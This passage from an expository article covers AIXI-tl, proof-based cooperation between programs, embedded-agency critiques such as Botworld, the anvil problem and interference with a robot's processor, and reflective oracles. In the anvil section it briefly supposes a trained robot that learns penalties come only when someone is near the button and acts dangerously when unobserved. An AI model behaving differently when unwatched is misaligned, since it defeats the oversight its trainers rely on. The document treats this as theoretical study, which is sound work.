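4. F can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if F proves S, then P". That statement is equivalent to S, so F proves S.
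5. Since F proves S, it can also prove that it does. Together with step 4, this gives a proof of P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction. "If F proves P, then P" then means that F is consistent, so if F could prove its own consistency, it would also prove the contradiction.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could safely have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore study PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it defects against the program that always cooperates.

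Programs can sometimes cooperate without reading each other's whole code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, they receive only a single number that measures how different the two players are. A program can cooperate when this number is small enough and defect otherwise, which lets near-copies cooperate without any proofs.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot may have to search forever, because its proofs have no length limit. A real program must stop at some point and defect if it has found no proof. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches.

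Let P(k) be a statement about a number k, such as the statement that two FairBots cooperate when each considers only proofs of at most k symbols. Suppose F proves that, for every sufficiently large k, P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Critch's theorem states that F then proves P(k) for all sufficiently large k, and that the proofs are short enough for the two programs to find.

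The proofs are short enough because one general argument covers every k. Applying it to a particular limit only adds the number k to the proof, which takes about log k symbols. Suppose the proof for a given k has 10,000 + 20 log₂ k symbols (the figures are invented). With a limit of 1,000 symbols, neither program finds a proof and both defect. With a limit of one million, the proof has about 10,400 symbols, well within the limit, and both cooperate. The two programs can have different limits and still cooperate, as long as both limits are large enough.

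A program that tried to simulate its copy would need more time than it has, however much it is given. A proof can be much shorter than the computation it describes, because it uses the structure of the copy's code instead of following every step. But a short proof may still be hard to find. If FairBot tried all strings in order, finding a proof of 10,400 bits would take about 2¹⁰⁴⁰⁰ attempts, and AIXI-tl's set-up time grows in the same way. A designer who already knows the argument could avoid this by starting the search with it.

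AIXI-tl and FairBot both search for proofs, but FairBot follows a fixed rule and cooperates once it has proved that its opponent will, while AIXI-tl uses proofs to find the candidate with the highest guaranteed reward. Against an opponent whose move is already settled, that candidate defects.

Cooperation can maximise AIXI-tl's reward if its action is to submit a program that plays on its behalf. Suppose its opponent has submitted FairBot with a large enough proof-search limit. If AIXI-tl submits a program that defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so AIXI-tl earns 1. If AIXI-tl submits FairBot, both programs cooperate and it earns 3. The environment now reads AIXI-tl's choice before responding, so ordinary reward maximisation is enough for cooperation, provided that some candidate can prove what the submitted programs will do.

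## AIXI-tl inside a physical machine

In the games against a copy, the second player was part of the environment but AIXI-tl itself was not. A real AIXI-tl would run on a computer inside its environment. Other agents could read its memory or measure its temperature, and a falling object could destroy it. Hutter's definition leaves all of this out, and critics argue that this makes AIXI and AIXI-tl poor models of a real intelligent machine.

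### The assumed boundary

In AIXI's equation, the history fixes the agent's past actions, but its future actions are free inputs to each environment program. The equation maximizes over the action in every future cycle, which assumes that the agent will still exist and choose well in every cycle up to the horizon. AIXI-tl makes the same assumption about its candidates, because V(p, h) is the reward that p would earn if it chose every action from now until the horizon.

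An agent is called dualistic, or Cartesian, if its model places its own computation outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to change how they think.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that this assumption makes AIXI an unsuitable ideal to build towards. Bensinger (2014) presents the case in *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. He claims that neither AIXI nor AIXI-tl can represent its own destruction or alteration, however much data and computing power it has.

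Bensinger also argues that AIXI-tl is too large to fit into its own hypothesis space. This is a mistake, because Hutter's algorithm limits the candidate programs, not the environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI does fall outside its own hypothesis space. The boundary between agent and environment is a separate problem, which AIXI and AIXI-tl share.

### A trade that requires a change of code

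Soares illustrated the problem in 2014 with a game in Botworld, a simulated grid world whose robots contain small computers. The game has two cells and lasts five time steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100, which Rob cannot take by force. The player programs Rob's computer and scores the total value of what robots in the left cell hold at the end.

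Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has already committed itself to the trade. Omega cannot simulate a large program to find out what Rob will do, so it inspects the first eight registers of Rob's memory. They must contain a simple program that waits, drops Rob's cargo and waits again. After the second wait, Rob may run anything stored in its other registers. The winning sequence is:

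| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to the right cell | Waits |
| 2 | Waits, with the required program in its registers | Inspects the registers |
| 3 | Drops the $1 cargo | Drops the $100 cargo |
| 4 | Picks up the $100 cargo | Is free to take the $1 cargo |
| 5 | Returns to the left cell | |

Soares wrote a short fixed program that does this and scores 100. He then considered an AIXI-tl running on Rob's computer and playing the game repeatedly, so that it has time to learn. It never scores more than 1, because it controls only the output register, which holds Rob's next command, while its own code occupies the registers that Omega inspects. It can output the command to drop the cargo, but it cannot replace its code with the program Omega checks for. Larger values of l and t don't help, and AIXI itself would fail in the same way if Botworld could somehow run it.

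AIXI-tl can lose this game without having any false beliefs about Omega. It can correctly learn that none of its outputs ever leads to a trade. Hutter's Theorem 14 still holds, because it compares programs as candidates inside AIXI-tl. Soares's short program would earn no more than the others as a candidate, since Omega would still find AIXI-tl's code in the registers. But the game shows that AIXI-tl may not be the best program to install in a robot.

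One critic of the example blamed the robot's wiring, arguing that any agent would fail if its robot could not move right, and that people cannot rewrite their brains at will either. Soares replied that an ideal agent should win the game whether or not people could.

Letting AIXI-tl's output overwrite its own code is the obvious repair, but after the first overwrite the machine may no longer be running AIXI-tl, in which case nothing proved about AIXI-tl applies to it. A machine that knows little about its world would also probably replace its own code with something useless.

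Another participant in the discussion proposed a safer arrangement:

1. The machine gives AIXI-tl a description of its current state.
2. AIXI-tl's action is a complete new program for the robot.
3. The machine saves a backup of AIXI-tl in a register that the new program cannot reach.
4. The new program runs to its end, and then the machine restores AIXI-tl from the backup.

The programs must come from a language in which every program finishes, so that the machine always reaches the last step. AIXI-tl then counts the whole run of a program as one cycle. This arrangement can win Soares's game, because Omega inspects only eight registers and the backup can be stored in another. It also leaves AIXI-tl's definition unchanged. Finding the right program by trial and error might take a very long time, but Rob can read Omega's code, so a good candidate program could work out what Omega requires.

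Even with this repair, AIXI-tl has no control over the backup, and an Omega that insisted on an empty backup register would defeat it. The proposer suggested letting each new program choose where to store the backup, with an automatic check that it will restore AIXI-tl afterwards.

### An opponent with a thermometer

Soares's second game does not require anyone to read code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, but has to do an expensive calculation to find out how to exploit. Omega can cooperate or defect. The payoffs, with Rob's first, are:

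| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Heavy calculations heat Rob's computer. Omega measures the temperature and defects if and only if the computer heats up. A program that cooperates after little computation keeps the computer cool and earns 2.

AIXI-tl runs up to 2ˡ candidates in every cycle. It therefore heats up even if it decides to cooperate, so Omega defects and AIXI-tl earns 1. One candidate may cooperate after a trivial calculation, but AIXI-tl still runs all the others before following it. More computing power doesn't help, because a larger l means more candidates and more heat.

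AIXI-tl is also unlikely to discover the reason. Its computer is hot in every round, so it never sees what Omega does when the computer is cool. In its model, only actions affect the environment, not the amount of calculation behind them.

One reader suggested that Rob should run hot in every round but usually cooperate, so that Omega could learn nothing from its temperature. This would not work in Soares's game, because Omega follows a fixed rule and defects against any hot machine, but it could work against an opponent that adapts. If Rob cooperates with probability q, such an opponent earns 2q by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate when q is above one half. Rob could then defect almost half the time and average nearly 2.5.

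Letting AIXI-tl write programs helps here too. It could write a simple program that cooperates for the next nine rounds while AIXI-tl is switched off. If the computer cools quickly enough, Rob earns 1 in the round when AIXI-tl chooses the program and 2 in each of the other nine, an average of 1.9. But a designer has to provide this option in advance, because AIXI-tl cannot decide to think less. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality handles the game more directly, because heat can count against a program like any other effect of running it.

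### The falling anvil

In the two games, AIXI-tl misses a reward that another program could have earned. In the anvil problem, it may destroy itself because it expects to keep running afterwards.

Suppose a robot earns 0.5 in every cycle, has 100 cycles left and can drop an anvil on its own computer. In reality this would end its rewards. Three kinds of hypothesis fit its history. In the first, with a share s of the weight, rewards stop when the anvil lands. In the second, the anvil makes no difference. In the third, with a share b, the reward doubles to 1. Leaving the anvil alone is worth 50, and dropping it is worth

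50(1 − s − b) + 100b = 50 + 50(b − s).

An agent that maximises this value drops the anvil if b is greater than s.

Bensinger expects s to be small because a percept has arrived in every cycle so far, and a program that reproduces this history and then stops is longer than one that carries on. He compares predicting an end to predicting that a series of numbers will continue with the word "pineapple". The share b could come from misleading experience. If dirt on the camera lens has often spoiled the robot's view, the robot might expect to see better with the camera out of the way. It cannot correct this mistake, because the test destroys the robot.

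Xia's first remedy is to train the robot by lowering its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Solomonoff's method generalises well, so after eight dangers the robot should recognise a ninth. Bensinger raises three objections:

- The robot learns to predict what its trainers consider dangerous, so it may ignore a danger they would not notice.
- It may accept a small penalty if it suspects a large reward beyond it. To deter it reliably, the expected penalty would have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn.
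- It may learn that penalties come only when someone is near the button, and try the anvil when nobody is there.

Xia also proposes attaching a scanner to the robot's circuits so that their state becomes part of its percepts. Bensinger replies that the robot would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still assume that its future choices do not depend on those circuits.

### Hypotheses about the agent's body

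Xia also suggests adding programs that halt, to represent death, but Cole Wyeth points out in a comment on Bensinger's post that the universal mixture already contains programs that stop printing. Death then means no further reward, which is the worst possible outcome if no reward is negative. If all rewards lay between −1 and 0, death would be the best outcome, and the agent would seek its own destruction.

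Each new percept rules out the programs that would have stopped by then. AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on its actual path therefore tends to zero, even if the real danger is high. But AIXI can still expect death from an action it has never taken, since a thousand safe cycles without dropping the anvil are weak evidence that dropping it is safe.

A program can also keep running and predict that rewards end. It might simulate the whole room, including the robot, and read the rewards from the robot's simulated sensors. When the simulated anvil crushes the sensors, the program prints zeros.

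Bensinger accepts that AIXI's class of programs includes some with a realistic view of the agent, but doubts that they would receive enough weight. He argues that for each one, a simpler program matches the past but makes unrealistic predictions about the future. One commenter, Cyan, replied that the unrealistic program is the longer one, because it needs an exception to the laws of physics for the agent's own computer. Another, itaibn0, answered that every program must treat that computer as special, because the program has to connect the computer to the agent's actions and percepts.

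Cyan has the better argument about the anvil. A simulation has to specify where to insert the actions and where to read the percepts, but it can apply the same physics to those places as to everything else. If the robot has seen anvils crush other cameras and motors, the simulation predicts that an anvil would crush the robot's own too. The robot can also gather direct evidence if it runs on several machines in different places. Whenever one is destroyed, the robot loses its view and control there, and can infer what losing the last one would mean.

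Alteration of the robot's processor is a harder case. Suppose a magnet will scramble the processor but leave the sensors and motors intact. The simulation may predict exactly how the processor will change, but it then replaces the processor's output with the action on its input tape. AIXI's equation assumes that this action will be the best available, so AIXI expects to act as well as before and has no reason to avoid the magnet.

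The mixture also contains more elaborate simulations that ignore the input tape once the magnet is near and let the scrambled processor control the motors. AIXI can therefore represent damage to itself indirectly, as an environment that overrides its actions. The critics' claim is too strong about what the hypothesis class contains, but they are right that nothing in AIXI's design favours these hypotheses. The agent would need evidence for them.

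### When the right hypothesis is too slow

AIXI-tl's limited computing power adds another difficulty, because its candidates can count only the rewards they can justify within t steps. Suppose two hypotheses fit the history of the robot with the anvil. A slow simulation of physics, with a weight of 16, predicts a reward of 50 if the robot leaves the anvil alone and 0 if the robot drops it. A fast, crude program, with a weight of 1, predicts 50 for leaving it alone and 100 for dropping it. AIXI compares 16 × 50 + 50 = 850 with 100 and leaves the anvil alone. If no candidate can prove anything useful about the slow simulation, AIXI-tl compares 50 with 100 and drops the anvil.

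Larger limits would solve this problem. A short proof about the simulation, or a simpler model, might also be enough. For example, a candidate can predict the effect of an anvil by treating the computer as a box that stops working when something heavy hits it, without simulating all 2ˡ programs inside.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* objects that AIXI defines intelligence only by constructing an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. An embedded agent is always smaller than its world, so it has to rely on simplified models. This difficulty would remain even if the agent's model had no boundary between the agent and its environment.

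### Hutter on mortal robots

Before these critics wrote, Hutter had already discussed robots that can break down. He expects a robot to maintain itself because a malfunction makes it worse at its task and so lowers its reward. A flat battery is a harder problem because the robot may work perfectly until the battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with no time to learn from the experience. Hutter concludes that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities to survive. Animals, for example, have reflexes, innate behaviour, internal rewards that depend on the state of their organs and, in some species, a protected childhood.

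Hutter thus treats survival as a learning problem that every inexperienced agent shares. Cyan made the same point about children, who would soon injure themselves without their parents watching them. According to Wyeth, Hutter also expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, as people see their own hands when they write.

Bensinger accepts that any agent makes mistakes when it lacks data, but objects that AIXI also starts with a biased prior, which more data may not correct. Hutter's remedies, innate fears and a protected childhood, can keep a robot alive, and they answer the practical worry about anvils. But they cover only the dangers that a designer or parent foresees, so they do not show that the robot will ever recognise a new way of altering its processor.

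### When something else chooses the action

In 2024 Wyeth found a way for the agent to get the missing evidence. Defining AIXI as the policy with the highest value does not determine what it should do after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. The usual extension takes those actions as given. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has played badly, and learning nothing from the friend's mistakes about how the controller works.

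Suppose engineers hold a magnet near the robot's processor, and the magnet reverses left and right. The robot would have chosen "right", but the processor outputs and records "left", and the arm moves left. Under the usual extension, the history contains the action "left" followed by a movement to the left, which looks normal. The hypothesis that the magnet reverses actions is true, but the agent rules it out because it predicts a movement to the right after "left".

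In Wyeth's alternative, the agent uses the past percepts in each cycle to work out what it would have done in every earlier cycle, and uses those actions instead of the recorded ones. In the example, it calculates "right" and sees the arm move left. This rules out the hypothesis that the magnet is harmless and supports the true one.

Let μ be an environment, f a rule by which something changes the agent's actions, and μ_f the environment that behaves like μ but applies f to every action it receives. Wyeth proves that when f interferes with the modified agent in μ, each sequence of percepts has the same probability as when ordinary AIXI interacts with μ_f. The two agents therefore earn the same expected reward. If f is computable, AIXI's class of environments includes μ_f, so the agent can learn about the interference as it learns about anything else.

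Wyeth's answer to the anvil problem builds on this theorem but is less formal. Engineers first interfere with the agent's processor in harmless ways while the agent observes the effects on its movements. The agent learns how physical changes to the processor alter its actions, and can infer that an anvil would alter them permanently. It then has a reason to avoid both the anvil and the magnet. It can represent interference with its choices, but it still cannot represent the choices themselves as products of the processor.

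This is the most complete reply to the objection that AIXI cannot learn about damage. It needs some careful supervision at the start, and it multiplies the computing time by roughly the number of past cycles. It also assumes that the agent can calculate the action it should have taken, but a real machine can only approximate that action. If the machine later gets more computing power, its recalculated actions may differ from its earlier ones even though nothing interfered. Wyeth suggests that the machine might then treat its earlier mistakes as interference and seek still more computing power to prevent them, but has not been able to prove this.

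Upgrades therefore remain an open problem. AIXI assigns no value to a faster processor for its own computation, because its value calculation already assumes that its future choices will be optimal. AIXI-tl could benefit from a larger t, but V(p, h) is calculated with p choosing the later actions, so no candidate's value estimate can include the benefit of replacing p with a better program.

| Problem | Would more computing power solve it? | What else could help |
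|---|---|---|
| Omega inspects the code | No | Letting AIXI-tl write programs and then restoring it |
| Omega measures the heat | No, it adds heat | A simple program that plays while AIXI-tl is off |
| No evidence about damage to the processor | No | Harmless interference and recalculated actions |
| The physical hypothesis is too slow to use | Yes | A simpler model or a short proof |
| The agent cannot value an upgrade | No | A model in which later choices depend on the hardware |

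### Removing the boundary

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents patterned on AIXI whose code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it. Their later paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), goes further in two steps. First the agent shares its storage with the environment, and then the environment also carries out all the agent's computations.

In the 2013 MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that any program we write will run on a computer that is part of the world. The agent is therefore just a block of memory on some computer or robot. Its contents at step t, written πₜ, include any program, memories and sensor readings stored there. The environment determines the contents at the next step, so the model has no separate actions or percepts.

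*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) sets out the ingredients of the definition. Let ρ be the probability that the environment produces certain contents next, u the utility of a sequence of contents, and γ the weight on each step's utility. The value of a sequence is

V(π₁…πₜ) = sum over πₜ₊₁ of ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) · [γₜ₊₁ · u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)].

The optimal agent is the π₁ with the highest V(π₁) among all initial contents of at most l bits. Without this limit, the best initial contents might be infinitely long.

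AIXI's equation has a maximum in every cycle because the agent can choose again each time, while Orseau and Ring's definition has only one, over the initial contents of the agent's memory. After that the environment determines everything, including what the agent computes, how hot it gets and whether it survives. Under this definition, the short program that scores 100 in Soares's first game ranks above AIXI-tl, which scores 1. If the initial contents lead the robot to drop the anvil, the later πₜ are the contents of a broken memory chip, and their low utility counts against the program that caused the damage.

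Orseau and Ring present this as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. It combines Legg's measure of intelligence with Russell's concern for the limits of a real machine.

Because the definition is so general, it gives little guidance on how to build an agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* says the framework can express any way of embedding an agent, but concludes that for this reason it is not the basis of a solution. Wyeth and Hutter think it seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

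The charge is fair if the aim is to explain how an agent should think. AIXI's definition specifies how to weigh hypotheses and plan, and Hutter can prove that its predictions converge. Orseau and Ring's definition specifies only that the agent is the best string of bits, which in a simple world might be a fixed list of commands. Someone outside the world also has to choose that string, since the agent does not exist until the bits are in place. But their definition counts every physical effect of running a program, so it works as a standard for comparing finished machines, where Hutter's ranking fails.

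Wyeth and Hutter prefer to change AIXI less. One of their proposals, joint AIXI, predicts the agent's actions and percepts with a single universal distribution. They also recommend reflective AIXI, which keeps the cycle of actions and percepts but uses a reflective oracle so that the agent's hypothesis class includes the agent itself.

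## Reflective oracles: agents that can model their equals

Reflective AIXI, the agent that Wyeth and Hutter recommend, grew out of an older problem in game theory. A player who predicts an opponent by Bayesian updating must start with a set of strategies the opponent might use. If the opponent reasons the same way, its strategy is a best reply to its own beliefs about the player, which tends to fall outside the player's set.

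### The grain of truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who play the same game infinitely often. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and maximises its expected payoff. They showed that if every player's prior gives non-zero probability to what the others actually do, the players learn to predict each other. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. This condition on the priors is called the grain of truth, and the grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that satisfies it.

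*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Strategy number t cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One further strategy never defects first. Whatever weights a player gives to these strategies, the best reply is also in the set.

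Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, breaks this property. Suppose a player gives probability 0.4 to tit-for-tat and 0.6 to an opponent that always defects, in a long game with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The player can compare two plans:

- Cooperate in the first round, and go on cooperating only if the opponent cooperated. Over the first two rounds this earns 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0.
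- Defect in the first round, and cooperate from then on only if the opponent cooperated in that round. This earns 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2.

After two rounds both plans earn the same, so the second is better. The second plan is not tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating, and it is not in the original set, because it returns to cooperation after a defection. If we add it, the best reply to the larger set may again lie outside it.

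A prior cannot give non-zero weight to every possible strategy, because there are too many. Restricting the prior to computable strategies also fails, because the best reply to a mixture of them is not, in general, computable. AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class for the same reason. A halting oracle does not solve this problem. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that any oracle with deterministic answers enlarges the hypothesis class, but the best predictor for the larger class is not computable with the same oracle.

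Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 if the coins match, player 2 earns 1 if they differ, and the loser earns 0. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that two deterministic programs playing this game could not both predict correctly, even without simulating each other. If player 1 shows heads and player 2 predicts it, player 2 shows tails. But if player 1 had predicted that, it would have shown tails too.

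Game theory's usual solution is to let players randomise. If both show heads half the time, neither can gain by changing. But the theory treats the players as separate from the rest of the world and assigns them these probabilities. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano wanted players that are ordinary programs in each other's environments.

### What a reflective oracle answers

Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about programs that toss coins and can query the same oracle. A query (T, x, p) asks whether the program T, given the input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than the fraction p. An oracle O is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a number q such that

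P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0),

and O answers the query as follows:

- always 1, meaning yes, if p < q;
- always 0, meaning no, if p > q;
- 0 or 1, possibly at random, if p = q.

Both probabilities refer to T running with O itself, so the definition requires consistency but does not give a way to achieve it. If T always outputs either 0 or 1, then q is exactly T's probability of outputting 1.

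Consider a program L that queries O about whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. L can make this query because it can contain its own source code. Let a be the probability that O answers 1, so L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were above 1/2, L would output 1 less than half the time, so O would always have to answer 0, and a would be 0. If a were below 1/2, O would always have to answer 1, and a would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a must be 1/2. L then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where O is allowed to answer at random. With a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning gives a = 0.3.

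A program can use O to find q as precisely as it likes by asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. But it can never confirm that q exactly equals a given number. This restriction is essential because if O reported exact probabilities, L could output 1 when its reported probability of outputting 1 was at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise, which would make every possible report false.

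The definition also covers programs that may run forever. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never finishes, q can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. O divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs, which turns a semimeasure into a probability measure. For a program that never outputs anything, any q is acceptable, so O's answers need not reveal whether a program halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no single method for solving the halting problem works with every reflective oracle.

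### Why such an oracle exists

An infinite table can list, for every query, the probability that O answers 1 and, for every program, the probability that it outputs 1. Two rules revise any such table. The first recalculates each program's probability from its next step and the old entries. The second sets each query's probability to 1 if the old probability for the query's program was above the query's threshold, to 0 if it was below, and to any value from 0 to 1 if the two were equal. A table describes a reflective oracle if revising it by these rules can leave it unchanged.

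For the program L, the only such table gives both the answer and the output a probability of 1/2. If the oracle had no freedom at equality, the answer would jump from 0 to 1 as L's probability passed 1/2, and every revision would change the table. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a stable table when the possible revisions meet certain convexity and continuity conditions, and Fallenstein and colleagues show that they do. The same theorem is a standard way to prove that Nash equilibria exist. For a finite set of queries about programs that refer only to one another and make a limited number of calls, one can also construct a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers.

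The fixed-point proof does not explain how to find an oracle in general. Leike and colleagues give a procedure that numbers all queries and builds up a table in levels:

1. At level k, choose answers to the first k queries, using only probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. Run each program in those queries for k steps, taking the oracle's answers from the table. Treat a program that hasn't finished as having no output, and allow for rounding errors.
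3. If the outputs contradict an answer, reject the table and try another.
4. If they do not, look for a table at level k + 1 that nearly agrees with this one. If every such table fails, go back a level.

Each check takes a finite time, and each level has finitely many possible tables, though by level 10 there are 1,025¹⁰, or about 10³⁰. The search never runs out of tables, because a true reflective oracle, suitably rounded, would pass every check. The search can therefore return to each level only finitely often, and its choices settle, level by level, on a reflective oracle, which is thus limit-computable. But nobody can tell when a level has settled, because a contradiction may appear only much later.

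No reflective oracle is computable. If a program could calculate O's answer probabilities to within 1/3, a variant of L could calculate O's answer about itself instead of querying O. This variant would use no random numbers, so O would have to give a definite answer about it, and the variant would then do the opposite of that answer.

### Building reflective AIXI

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) replace the programs in Solomonoff's and Hutter's definitions with programs that can toss coins and query the oracle O.

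The construction first replaces each program T with one that always finishes. The new program tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs O's answer to whether T's q is above 1/2. On tails, it moves the threshold to 3/4 if the answer is yes or 1/4 if it is no, then tosses again. If q is 0.7, the successive answers are the binary digits of 0.7, starting 1, 0, 1, 1. The program therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7. It needs two tosses on average, even if T would run for ever.

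The predictor then draws a program from the prior, calculates the probability that this program assigns to the history, and keeps the program with that probability. Otherwise it draws again, until it keeps a program and outputs the next bit that program generates. Suppose the history is 111 and the prior gives equal weight to two programs, one that flips a fair coin and one that always prints 1. When drawn, the coin program is kept one time in eight and the always-1 program every time, so the always-1 program supplies 8/9 of the predictions, as Bayes's rule requires.

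According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Single bit reflective oracles are enough*, this method needs prior weights that a program can calculate to any precision. Weights based on Kolmogorov complexity don't qualify, because a program can only approximate them from below. The construction by Leike and colleagues, which Wyeth and colleagues later set out in full, covers this case. Bayes's rule divides by the total probability of the history, and that division made Solomonoff's predictions so hard to compute. The new predictor instead queries O for the probability that the predictor itself gave to the history so far, and divides by that. This is not circular, because each calculation refers only to a shorter history.

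The resulting predictor is a program with access to O, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class, and it dominates every other member. Solomonoff's mixture also belongs to its own class, but no program in that class can compute its next-bit predictions. Programs with access to O can compute the reflective predictor's next-bit predictions, so an environment can output whichever bit the predictor assigns lower probability. This strategy defeats every computable predictor, but the reflective predictor assigns each bit a probability of 1/2. The environment then queries O about an exact tie and gets a random answer, so the prediction is correct.

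Kusum uses the same property to show that the reflective predictor can learn a partial pattern, such as one where every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn this pattern, although its rescaled version succeeds. The reflective predictor's class includes a hypothesis that copies the previous bit at even positions and uses the predictor's own forecasts at odd positions. This hypothesis therefore has some positive weight, say 2⁻³⁰. Both give the same forecasts for the odd bits, so dominance limits the predictor's total logarithmic loss on the even bits to 30 bits.

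To choose between actions α and β, whose values V lie between 0 and 1, reflective AIXI asks O about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2.

If α is worth 0.6 and β 0.5, this probability is 0.55, so O answers that it is above 1/2 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and O may answer at random, which is harmless because both actions are equally good. An agent with more than two actions compares them one at a time.

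Like the environments it considers, reflective AIXI is a program with access to the reflective oracle O, so its hypothesis class includes environments that contain copies of it. If O is limit-computable, so are the agent's action probabilities. Leike and Hutter could prove limit-computability only for nearly optimal versions of AIXI. O removes two of the difficulties they faced: probabilities that sum to less than one, and exact ties between the values of actions.

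With a reflective oracle, the environment used to prove AIXI uncomputable no longer leads to a contradiction. This environment runs a copy of the agent and gives a reward of 0 until the agent's action first differs from the copy's, then 1 for ever after. If the agent knows this and has two actions, α and β, the copy cannot take α with a probability above 1/2. Otherwise β would be the better action, and agent and copy would both always take β, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument excludes a probability below 1/2. Both must therefore take each action with probability 1/2, and since they make separate queries, their actions take two cycles on average to differ.

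### Matching pennies with an oracle

The oracle resolves matching pennies in the same way. Let a be the probability that player 1 shows heads, and b the probability that player 2 does. For player 1, heads is worth b and tails is worth 1 − b. The formula above gives (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b, so player 1 shows heads if O answers that b is above 1/2. For player 2, heads is worth 1 − a and tails is worth a, so player 2 shows heads if O answers that 1 − a is above 1/2.

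If b were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads and player 2 would always show tails, so b would be 0. If b were below 1/2, player 1 would always show tails and player 2 would always show heads, so b would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so b is 1/2, and similar reasoning gives a = 1/2. The randomness in the players' moves comes from O, not from coin tosses in their programs.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so two copies of this agent earn 1 each. Each copy can predict the other perfectly, but it holds the other's probabilities fixed when it compares its own two actions. So a reflective oracle lets an agent model its copy but does not give it Yudkowsky's reason for cooperating.

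### Learning an opponent in a known game

The players in this example had access to each other's programs. For players who have to learn about their opponents, Leike and colleagues proposed the class of everything computable with O. This class contains all computable policies and a best reply for each suitable prior over the class.

Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2016 paper suggested, but did not prove, that this would meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They prove it for infinitely repeated games with known, computable payoffs. Each player models every opponent as a universal mixture over all policies in the class and plays a best reply to these mixtures. For any ε above zero, play eventually stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players do not have to know that their opponents reason the same way.

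In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next round therefore end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless two actions have exactly equal value. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, used this fact to prove that in some very simple games, players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. Suppose each player's payoffs in matching pennies change by a small random real number. Exact ties then have probability zero, so neither player randomises. If the players learned to predict each other's definite moves, the losing player would change its move.

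Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. O can also create exact ties, because it determines how programs that never finish count in the mixture, so changing the payoffs need not prevent a tie. For example, if player 1's payoff for matching on heads rose by 0.5, a reflective oracle in the one-shot game would have player 2 show heads 40% of the time, which makes player 1's two actions equally good again. The reply is sound, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the oracle, since players without one have no way to arrange these ties.

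John Nachbar's impossibility results rest on a different assumption, that for every randomised policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class always takes actions to which the randomised one gives at least a certain probability. The reflective class violates this because it contains a contrarian policy that, in cycle t, queries O about what the t-th program would do and takes the opposite action. Every deterministic policy in the class is the t-th program for some t, and in cycle t it takes an action to which the contrarian policy gives probability zero.

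### Learning when the game is unknown

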